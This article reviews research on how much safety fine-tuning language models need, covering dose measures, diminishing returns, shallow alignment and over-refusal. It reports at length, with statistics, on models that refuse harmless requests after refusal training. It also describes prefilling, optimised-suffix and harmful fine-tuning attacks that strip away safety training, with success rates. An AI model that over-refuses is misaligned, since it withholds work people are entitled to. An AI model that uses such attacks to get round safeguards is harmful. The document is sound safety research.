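# The minimum-effective-intervention principle in safety fine-tuning: what further training gains and what it may damage

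## What is the minimum-effective-intervention principle, and how is an amount of safety training measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides its training into three stages. Pre-training on a large body of text gives the model its knowledge and abilities. Instruction fine-tuning teaches it to follow requests. The model will then try to fulfill harmful requests as well as harmless ones, so developers add a third stage, safety fine-tuning, to make it refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave as intended.

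The minimum-effective-intervention principle concerns how much of this third stage to use. A developer who follows it sets a safety target in advance and applies the least safety training that reaches it, because further training may damage the model in ways that safety tests do not show.

### How safety fine-tuning works

The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses demonstrations. Developers collect prompts with example answers, such as a refusal for each harmful prompt, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more probable. They minimise the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, averaged over the examples, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\theta$ the weights. Because the answers come from outside the model, SFT can make it more likely to produce text it would almost never have written itself.

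Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point, and $g(y)$ is the increase in the log-probability of answer $y$ relative to that copy. In the version Jain and colleagues studied, training maximises the average of $\log \sigma(\beta\, g(y_{\text{preferred}}) - \gamma\, g(y_{\text{rejected}}))$, where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants and $\sigma$ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1. Because $\sigma$ levels off near 1, a pair that already has a wide margin in favour of the preferred answer changes the model little.

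In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and a reward function scores them. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the average for their prompt and lowers the probability of the rest. The loss is $-A(x,y)\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi$ is the model and the advantage $A$ is the normalised score. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) stresses that the model therefore learns only from outputs to which it already gave some probability, and that this tends to keep it near its starting point.

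Some side effects of training appear in a model's internal state but not in its answers. As a model processes text, it keeps a long vector of numbers for each token. Each layer reads this vector and adds the result of its computation to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they usually take internal measurements there because it carries whatever one layer passes to the next.

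A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from those vectors. To build a simple one, a researcher averages the vectors for harmful prompts and subtracts the average for harmless prompts. The difference is a direction, and a new prompt's position along it serves as a harmfulness score. In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) computed such a direction from 64 prompts of each kind and found a flat boundary that perfectly separated the queries their model refused from those it answered. A working probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

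### The principle by analogy and in symbols

The idea of a minimum effective intervention comes from pharmacology. *Dose-Finding Based on Bivariate Efficacy-Toxicity Outcome Using Archimedean Copula* defines the minimum effective dose as the smallest dose with a clinically relevant and statistically significant effect. The maximum tolerated dose is the largest dose with acceptable toxicity. The interval between these two doses, if one exists, is the therapeutic range.

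The FDA guideline *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994) records that companies often first sold drugs at doses well into the range where more of the drug adds harm but little benefit. Its example is thiazide diuretics for high blood pressure, which caused potassium loss at such doses. The AIDS drug zidovudine also went on sale at a high dose, and later studies showed that lower doses worked as well and were far better tolerated. The guideline accepts the high first dose in that case because patients urgently needed a treatment. It also warns against relying on the minimum effective dose alone, since patients differ and the concept does not weigh benefits against harms at each dose.

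For a language model, the principle becomes a constrained minimisation:

$$\min_\theta \; D(p_\theta, p_{\theta_0}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(\theta) \ge s^*$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $D$ is a distance between the two models and $s^*$ is the fixed target. $S$ can be the "expected safety value" from *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which is the average safety score of the model's answers to harmful prompts. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on that measure, so in this formulation only the distance term protects the answers to harmless prompts.

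A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$. It is zero when two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 20% of the time. The nearest model that does so 5% of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.09 from the original, and the nearest that never does so has one of about 0.22. Removing the last five percentage points therefore adds more divergence than removing the first fifteen, so a stricter target can require disproportionately more change even when the training changes nothing unnecessarily.

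In practice, a developer trains a series of models with increasing amounts of safety training and picks the first that meets the target, so the amount chosen only approximates the minimum.

The principle is a working hypothesis without a founding paper, but several papers contain related ideas. The closest is the "minimal targeted update", which Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi define in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (2024) as the distribution with the lowest KL divergence from the original among all those that never produce the unwanted outputs. This distribution gives the unwanted outputs zero probability and scales up everything else in proportion. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) describes a softer version, in which chosen features of the text must reach required average values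 while KL divergence from the original is kept as low as possible to prevent forgetting. The theorem in *RL's Razor* is similar. It shows that with a pass-or-fail reward and some simplifying conditions, RL converges on the model nearest to the starting model among those that always pass.

Other formulations differ in what they optimize and what they constrain. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) maximizes reward minus a KL penalty while keeping safety at or above a threshold. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) maximizes reward within a fixed limit on KL divergence, and *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs* (2025) limits the change in the weights instead. *Just Enough Shifts* similarly limits the intervention used to correct over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests.

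### Three testable claims

The case for stopping early rests on three claims, and each could turn out false.

**Safety gains flatten as the number of safety examples rises.** Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, trained one model on between 600 and 1,800 safety examples. The share of unsafe answers fell from 2.75% at 600 examples to 1.00% at 1,000, and then only to 0.70% at 1,600 and 1,800. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the result shows a plateau only on familiar kinds of prompts. The claim would be wrong if the share of unsafe answers kept falling steadily across the amounts of training developers actually use, or if the plateau on familiar prompts hid continuing gains against new attacks.

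**Side effects keep rising after safety has flattened.** In one experiment in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), the training data contained only refusals. Refusal of harmful prompts levelled off within a few steps, but refusal of harmless prompts kept climbing, passing 80% by step 10 in three models and by step 30 in the other two. Other results count against the claim. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, over-refusal barely changed, from 11.4% at 600 examples to 12.2% at 1,800. In some runs of *Safety for Whom?* (2026), additional training lowered over-refusal and raised compliance with harmful requests, the opposite of what the claim predicts. However, two runs in that paper that differed only in their random seed could score 8 percentage points apart on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, so smaller differences may be noise.

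**Ordinary tests miss some of the side effects.** "Ordinary" must mean a named set of tests, such as attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts with which the model complies) plus a few ability benchmarks. Otherwise no result could refute the claim, because every side effect stops being hidden once someone builds a test for it. A broad audit of both behaviour and internal measurements would refute the claim if it found no damage beyond what the named tests had already shown at the same dose. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for repairing safety losses, uses several benchmarks even for safety itself, because any single one is an unreliable summary.

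The principle assumes that safety gains level off with more training, that side effects keep growing, and that ordinary tests miss some of the harm. If safety kept improving, stopping early would give up protection. If side effects stopped growing, extra training would only use more computing time. If ordinary tests caught everything, a developer could plot benefits and harms together and choose a point on the curve, without a general presumption in favour of less training.

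### Units of dose

There is no standard unit for the amount of safety training. The most common measure is the number of examples, which leaves out how much each example changes the model. Li and colleagues trained a model on the same 1,200 examples in 108 ways, varying the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the number of examples per update and the number of passes through the data. The table compares the two extremes of their search with the setting that gave the best balance of safety and over-refusal.

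| Run on 1,200 examples | Learning rate | Examples per update | Passes | Updates | Learning rate × updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.000001 | 256 | 1 | 5 | 0.000005 |
| Best balance | 0.000001 | 8 | 2 | 300 | 0.0003 |
| Heaviest | 0.00005 | 8 | 3 | 450 | 0.0225 |

The optimiser they used rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one update, so the last column is a rough ceiling on how far a weight can move. That ceiling differs 4,500-fold between the lightest and heaviest runs. Actual movement will differ by less, since successive updates partly cancel, but both runs could be reported simply as "1,200 examples".

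Safety training can also be measured by the share of safety data in the training mix, but this share is easily confounded with the number of safety examples. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which covers a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, increased the number of refusal examples while holding the number of general examples constant. General data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, though on a test of only 34 prompts. To separate the effects of share and count, the paper then fixed the number of refusal examples at 1,539 and varied only the general data. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), every mix has 10,000 records, of which none, half or all concern safety, so share and count rise together and their effects cannot be distinguished.

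The same share of refusal examples can also affect models differently. After training on 95% harmless and 5% refusal examples, the Arabic study's ALLaM model refused 92.4% of harmful prompts, while its Fanar model refused 79.0%. The FDA guideline describes similar individual variation in patients. Data quality matters too. In *DataRx* (2026), which mixes safety examples into training on school mathematics, different safety datasets had markedly different effects.

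Training steps and epochs (full passes through the data) measure duration. They are useful for comparing runs of the same method but often misleading across methods. In *ReSI* (2026), a step of supervised training is one update to the weights, whereas a step of RL is a whole round of generating answers and training on them. The learning rate measures the strength of training. In the synthetic experiments of Jain and colleagues, a higher rate pushed the internal representations of safe and unsafe inputs further apart.

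One can also measure safety training by the number of weights it changes, but changing the same number of weights can have very different effects. Qi and colleagues updated 1% of the weights of Llama3-8B for 100 iterations. Attack success on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, fell from 62.5% to 19.1% when they chose the weights most relevant to safety, but only to 55.6% when they chose weights at random.

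Distance from the starting model measures how much training changed the model, regardless of the recipe used. Shenfeld and colleagues tested which kind of distance best predicts forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. In a small image-classification experiment, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34–58% for measures of weight change and 52–55% for changes in internal activations. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. They measured it on prompts from the newly trained task. In safety training, those would be mostly harmful prompts, where a large shift from compliance to refusal is the purpose. A KL figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the prompts it covers and the direction of the divergence.

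Interpolation gives the finest control over the amount of safety training. Jain and colleagues took the weights before and after safety training, $W_0$ and $W_1$, and built models with weights $W_0 + \alpha(W_1 - W_0)$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the starting model, 1 gives the trained model, and values above 1 extend the change in the same direction. The amount can therefore vary smoothly while the data and method stay fixed. In their model trained on demonstrations, values above 1 increased resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safety training) and preserved performance on safe inputs, so a full training run does not necessarily overshoot the useful amount.

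### Three kinds of evidence

Much of the relevant research does not vary safety training at all, and its bearing on the principle depends on what it does vary.

Evidence specific to safety training comes from experiments that change the training and compare the result with a suitable control. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on adversarial prompts raised an 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks from 20–22% to 74–84%. Based on a control run, it attributes the increase to the adversarial data rather than to fine-tuning in general. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) similarly compares safety datasets with 100,000 examples unrelated to safety.

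Studies of post-training in general compare a model before and after all the training that follows pre-training, and safety training may be a small part of that. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the data mix of the open model Olmo 3. Two of the safety datasets in that mix, CoCoNot and WildJailbreak, supply about 61,000 (3%) of the 2.1 million demonstrations and about 10% of the 150,000 preference pairs. If such a model became overconfident after post-training, the mathematics, chat or instruction-following data could also be the cause.

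Other-task evidence comes from fine-tuning for purposes unrelated to safety. It includes the language-model results in *RL's Razor*, which come from training on mathematics, science questions and tool use. It also includes the finding, reviewed in *SafeTune*, that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions with no harmful examples makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Such work can show how fine-tuning disturbs a model, but safety-specific experiments are needed to measure how much a given amount of safety training disturbs it.

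## How much safety training does a model need, and does a small amount last?

A few hundred to a thousand well-chosen safety examples are usually enough to make a small or medium-sized model refuse most plainly harmful requests. This protection is much less certain to withstand attackers or later training, which is the weakest part of the case for minimal safety training.

### Early experiments on the amount of safety data

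In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture. To make the safety examples, they rephrased harmful questions as instructions and had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, most of them refusals. The questions came from a collection that Anthropic had gathered by paying people to provoke its models.

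Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions when researchers checked its replies by hand. To compare different amounts of safety data, they used a separate model to score the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 4. Scores began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, about 0.5% of the training mix, and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. With 2,000, the model also refused more than half of a set of harmless prompts. Models whose safety examples were phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models whose examples were phrased as instructions. All the test prompts were direct requests, and the researchers expected that skilled attackers could still jailbreak their models.

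*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its model family of the same name, covers much larger amounts of safety data. Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples, so the smallest amount above zero was about 1,000 samples. It scored the resulting models' replies with reward models trained on human judgements. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed the same.

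The worst replies also became gradually rarer as the amount of safety training grew. Meta describes safety as a long-tail problem, where the difficulty comes from a small number of very specific cases. Average scores can level off while rare failures are still declining, so an amount of training that looks sufficient on average may be too small for the cases that matter most. The size of the effect is hard to judge because reward-model scores cannot be converted into a rate of harmful answers.

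Meta stopped collecting safety demonstrations after a few thousand, because the model's own safe replies were often more detailed than those its annotators wrote, and relied on reinforcement learning from then on. Over several later rounds of expert attacks and retraining, the number of successful attack prompts each tester could write per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Protection against human attackers therefore kept improving long after the first few thousand demonstrations, but the rounds changed the data and the method as well as the amount of training, so these results don't isolate the effect of the amount.

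### A thousand examples for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on 1,000 examples could make such models safe. Each example contains a harmful request, reasoning that applies a written safety policy to it, and a final answer. The team trained five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all of which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Training took five passes through the data, or about 40 weight updates.

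Across four safety benchmarks, the share of safe replies rose by an average of 40 percentage points. It rose from 35.8% to 90.3% in the smallest model and from 68.4% to 96.1% in the largest. The researchers also trained two of the models on SafeChain, an earlier dataset of 40,000 safety examples with reasoning, and on STAR-1 examples that scored lower for quality.

| Safety data | Examples | Safe replies, 1.5B model | Safe replies, 7B model |
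|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, random sample | 1,000 | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, complete | 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1, medium quality score | 1,000 | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, high quality score | 1,000 | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Using 40 times as much SafeChain data added only 5.2 points in one model and 3.5 in the other. Replacing 1,000 SafeChain examples with 1,000 of the best STAR-1 examples added 24.2 and 26.2 points. The small gains from more SafeChain data support the claim that safety gains flatten. But a developer with only SafeChain could conclude that the 7B model had reached its limit at about 70%, when better data would have taken it above 90%.

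Producing a small training set can also require a much larger dataset. To get their 1,000 examples, Wang and colleagues collected about 41,000 distinct harmful requests, had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning and an answer for each, and used GPT-4o to score them. Only 2,368 received full marks, and the researchers selected the final 1,000 from these while keeping a balance of topics and sources.

The same safety training also doesn't suit every model. Removing the reasoning from the examples lowered the safety of three reasoning models by an average of 18.5 points. In three ordinary chat models, which answer directly, the examples without reasoning raised safety by 14.3 points, compared with 10.7 for the full version.

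### A closer look at small doses

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested small amounts of safety data in finer steps. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus between 50 and 1,000 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety dataset. They compared random selection with "behaviour-aware" sampling, which picks examples where the reply refuses a harmful request. The version below also spreads the examples evenly across categories of harm. The attack success rates come from SALAD-Bench prompts that use jailbreak techniques.

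| Safety examples added | Harm score (0–4), random | Harm score, behaviour-aware | Attack success, random | Attack success, behaviour-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 350 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
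| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Safety improves quickly up to about 250 examples, then much more slowly. With random selection, going from 150 to 250 examples lowered attack success by 13 points, while going from 500 to 1,000 lowered it by only 1.6 points. Better selection helps most when there are few examples. On the harm score, 150 behaviour-aware examples did about as well as an estimated 205 random ones, assuming the score falls linearly between the sample sizes measured. By 500 examples, the difference between the two selection methods was within the margin of error.

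The paper's headline result is a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% more data. The reduction matches the result for a different form of behaviour-aware sampling, which chooses refusals by their similarity to known harmful material. With 100 examples, that method lowered the harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.39. But 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%, and the abstract of the published version, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, repeats the smaller figure. The result may also be partly luck, since it comes from a single run and the same method scored slightly worse, at 1.44, with 150 examples. The version in the table, which the researchers ran repeatedly, reduced harmfulness by 33% with 100 examples, compared with 22% for random selection.

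The starting model matters too. After training on 100 random safety examples, Llama 3 had a harm score of 1.80, while Llama 3 Instruct, which had already had safety training, scored 0.83. Giving an existing chat model 100 safety examples therefore supplements the safety training it has already had.

Other recent studies find early plateaus. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) varied the number of jailbreak examples used to train models that send each token through only some of their sub-networks. In most settings, 25–50% of the available examples worked about as well as all of them, though results fluctuated more under stronger attacks such as persuasion. *SPARD* (2026) mixed safety examples into training on school mathematics and found that a carefully chosen share of around 3% or more could be enough. Larger shares brought diminishing returns and eventually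 slightly worse results, which the paper attributes to redundant or less relevant examples.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) used the least safety training, a single example, to repair models whose safety harmful fine-tuning had destroyed. After training on 500 harmful examples, three models had attack success rates of 98.5%, 99.1% and 99.1%. Fine-tuning on one safety example lowered these to 0.0%, 16.4% and 10.3%, slightly below the rates before the harmful training. One example can't teach a model which of the many possible requests are harmful, so it must have reactivated something the models had kept. Restoring safety can therefore take far less training than creating it, but a behaviour that one example can restore may also be easy to remove.

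### Shallow safety alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They call this shallow safety alignment. One of the models they tested, Meta's safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

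Those opening words account for most of the effect of safety training. Forcing the base model, which had no safety training, to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%. In ordinary text, people who refuse a request seldom go on to fulfil it, so the base model had already learned to keep refusing once a reply began with a refusal.

To measure how far into a response the change reached, the researchers fed the base model and the safety-trained model the same harmful answers and calculated the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at each position. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. Attackers can exploit this by prefilling, which means writing the first words of a compliant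 reply and letting the model continue. As the researchers prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, attack success rose from near zero to over 50%.

Later fine-tuning can undo the protection through the same few tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The start of the reply changed most. Meta had trained this model with safety demonstrations, reinforcement learning and further refinement, so too little safety training is unlikely to explain why its protection was so shallow.

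This is the strongest objection to the minimum-effective-intervention principle, because the principle can favour a shallow solution. If the safety target counts only harmful answers to direct requests, training can meet it by changing just the opening words of the model's answers. The trained model then almost never begins a harmful answer on its own, so how it would continue one barely affects its safety score. A developer who stops at the first model to reach the target may therefore choose one that fails as soon as an attacker gets past the opening.

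### Is shallow alignment unfinished learning?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that safety training starts a change throughout the reply but completes it only near the beginning. The cross-entropy loss is a sum with one term, $-\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, for each token $y_t$ of the reply, given the prompt $x$ and the reply so far, $y_{<t}$. The gradient of each term determines how strongly that token affects the model's weights during training. Bach and colleagues give two reasons why later tokens should have a weaker effect. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes the signal. Early tokens are also part of the context for every later prediction, so the weights that affect them receive contributions from many terms in the sum.

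To find where learning is incomplete, they count "base-favored tokens", which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. Harmful contexts had about 45 of these tokens at the first positions and about 35 from position 15 onwards, while harmless contexts had about 30 and 25.

On their own, these counts are weak evidence. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so whenever two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the other model does. Most of the tokens the researchers found were punctuation, formatting and common words. The counts also fell as the reply went on, although the theory predicts that learning is least complete late in the reply. The researchers therefore have to attribute the high early counts to a different cause, conflict during training. They also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat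 version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may not come from safety training.

An experiment on the model's output better supports the theory of incomplete learning. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, the researchers lowered the score of each token that the base model favored more than the Instruct model did, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This exaggerated the change that training had already made. The success rate of four-token prefilling attacks fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most ability scores moved by less than two points. The existing change at later positions was evidently in a useful direction but too weak, as the theory predicts.

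They then trained a similar correction into Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 330 harmful requests with answers, plus mathematics problems to preserve its abilities. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 23.0% to 0.5%. Other attacks add an optimised suffix, a string of text that an algorithm finds by searching for whatever makes the model comply. Their success rate fell from 51.0% to 0.4%. A simpler method from Qi and colleagues trains the model on examples that start with a harmful answer and then turn to a refusal. It did almost as well in the same comparison, with rates of 0.8% and 1.6%.

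### Would more of the same training go deeper?

The evidence suggests that adding more ordinary refusals would not solve the problem. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that repeated updates with standard SFT or DPO still mainly change the early tokens. This happens because a model tends to continue a reply the way it began. After "I cannot", a base model already assigns high probability to the rest of a refusal, so those later tokens produce little loss and little learning. Each update therefore barely changes the model's predictions for later tokens, and the next update has the same limited effect.

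When a training example has a harmful beginning followed by a refusal, the model gives the refusal a low probability, so the loss is large even though the refusal comes late in the response. Standard training rarely includes such examples. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write demonstrations don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful beginning from which it could learn to recover.

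The order of training can also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version. Over 200 unsafe replies, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models resisted prefilling better. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation and a decision before it replies. The largest changes from training then fall around the decision rather than on the first words.

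The problem may also lie partly in how a model uses what it has learned. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies. The model's internal state at those markers clearly indicated that the content was harmful, and this signal grew stronger further into the reply. The signal was far less clear at the reply's ordinary words. The model thus had information about harm that was not controlling its output, and training on more examples of harmful requests would not necessarily fix that.

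Together these results weaken the objection that a small amount of safety training is shallow *because* it is small. Llama-2-7B-Chat was shallow after extensive safety training, and training it on 330 harmful requests with a suitable method made it much harder to attack. The objection does establish that a safety target must test more than the opening of a reply.

### Does safety training survive later training?

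Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model again for other purposes after safety training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied whether safety survives this further training in agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. Plaut used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication but doesn't give the new dose. A safe agent would check the records or ask before acting.

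Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, on half of the tasks, and tested them on the other half. Some models trained for safety, some for helpfulness, and some for safety first and helpfulness second. Two other models scored the results, and each trained model received its test scores from the one that had not supplied its training preferences. The surviving share of the safety gain was:

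$$\text{Persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - \text{Safety}_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{\text{Safety}_{\text{safety only}} - \text{Safety}_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

A value of 1 means that helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means that it removed all of it. The average was 0.84 at both strengths of training that Plaut tried, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When Plaut reversed the order, the later safety training removed almost all of the helpfulness gain, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04.

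These results count against the view that safety training is always fragile, but they provide little evidence about whether a small amount lasts. The two full safety datasets contained 11,073 and 13,380 preference pairs, and each run used the pairs from its half of the tasks. Plaut did not vary the number of pairs. The later training rewarded helpfulness on similar tasks and was not designed to remove safety. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective in this setting, which would make it a weak test of whether the safety training lasts.

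There is also evidence that the timing of safety data affects how well its effects last. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens of text. The safety interventions were examples of refusals, harmful texts rewritten with explanations of the risks and, in some models, tags marking unsafe content. These interventions began after 0%, 20% or 60% of pre-training, and the models saw only safe text until then. A fourth condition used only safe text throughout.

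With ordinary text generation, starting the safety interventions 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining gave the safest models, both before and after instruction fine-tuning. After further harmless training on school mathematics, the 20% start gave the strongest protection. SafeBeam, a generation method that drops candidate replies likely to lead to the unsafe-content tag, worked best when the interventions began at the very start, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. Average scores on seven ability benchmarks ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the earliest start scored highest.

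An earlier start also meant more safety data. The interventions covered all 600 billion tokens in the first condition, the last 480 billion in the second and the last 240 billion in the third. The first condition was not the safest in every comparison, as it should have been if quantity alone determined safety, so timing appears to matter separately. Because the study concerns pre-training, it can't show how many fine-tuning examples a finished model needs.

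### The minimum effective dose depends on the target

In Pham and colleagues' experiment, the amount of safety training needed depended on the target. An average harm score below 1 on direct harmful prompts took 250 examples. Getting attack success on jailbreak prompts below 10% took 500 random examples or 350 behaviour-aware ones. No number of examples they tried, up to 1,000, brought it below 5% with any selection method.

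The same 1,000 examples can also be enough to pass one safety test and too few to pass another. After training on STAR-1, Wang and colleagues' 7B model gave safe replies to 99.0% of the direct requests in one benchmark but only 87.6% of the adversarial prompts in another. A developer aiming for 95% would have met that target on the first benchmark but needed more training or different data to meet it on the second. For prefilling attacks, a few hundred examples of a suitable kind can be enough, while adding ordinary refusals may never be.

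The amount of safety training needed to withstand later fine-tuning is still unknown. Bach and colleagues found that their correction also reduced the harm caused by subsequent training on ordinary instructions, from 21.4% to 4.4%, but they changed the training method, not the amount. Finding the minimum would require giving a series of models increasing amounts of safety training, then fine-tuning them all further in the same way. None of these studies included that experiment. Until one does, a result such as "1,000 examples are enough" applies only to the model as released, not to versions that others fine-tune later.

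## Does more safety training make models refuse harmless requests?

Training a model on refusals usually makes it refuse more harmless requests, and this over-refusal can keep growing after the model has stopped getting better at refusing harmful ones. The size of the increase depends heavily on the rest of the training data, and adding harmless requests with normal answers can slow or even reverse it.

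### How over-refusal tests work

XSTest contains 250 handwritten, expert-checked prompts that look harmful but are harmless. A typical one asks how to kill a Python process. The test also includes 200 harmful prompts for contrast, but only the harmless ones count towards the over-refusal rate.

Larger tests use language models to write the prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes several. For OR-Bench, one model generated 1,319 prompts from a list of toxic words, and several other models checked the prompts. GPT-4 generated OKTest's 300 prompts in a similar way, and people then reviewed them. *Safety for Whom?* uses 1,539 pairs of prompts on the same political topics. Each pair has one request for facts and one for something like propaganda or targeted persuasion.

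Scoring rules also vary. Some researchers search the reply for phrases such as "I cannot", while others have a language model classify it. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) counts a reply to a harmless prompt as a refusal if it contains any disclaimer, even when it goes on to answer. Over-refusal rates are therefore hard to compare across papers, and changes within one paper are more informative.

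### What happens as the number of refusals grows

Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general instructions plus 256 to 2,048 harmful requests, each answered with a bare refusal. The table shows the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model refused.

| Refusal examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52% | 44% | 50% | 69% |
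| 512 | 68% | 52% | 60% | 72% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 57% | 58% | 76% |
| 2,048 | 84% | 59% | 60% | 80% |

With 256 refusals in the training mix, every model complied with at most 5% of the harmful requests in each of two tests. With 512 or more, every model complied with at most 2%. Adding more refusals after that therefore mainly made the models refuse more harmless prompts, except for Gemma, whose over-refusal stopped rising at 512 examples. As the number of refusals grew, their share of the mix also rose, from 20% to 67%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their number from that of their share.

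The form of the examples also matters. Over-refusal in Llama stayed nearly flat when the replies explained the danger without a refusal phrase. A large amount of training does not have to produce high over-refusal, since Meta's chat version of the same Llama model, which went through far more training, answered 85% of the harmless prompts and complied with at most 7% of the harmful ones.

*Safety for Whom?* covers much heavier training. Its strongest configuration trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 requests for political persuasion, paired with refusals written by the model itself. Each epoch took about 5,000 weight updates. By epoch 4, the average share of unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks had fallen from 26.26% to 0.14%, but the number of harmless XSTest prompts the model refused had risen from 5 to 185 (2% to 74%).

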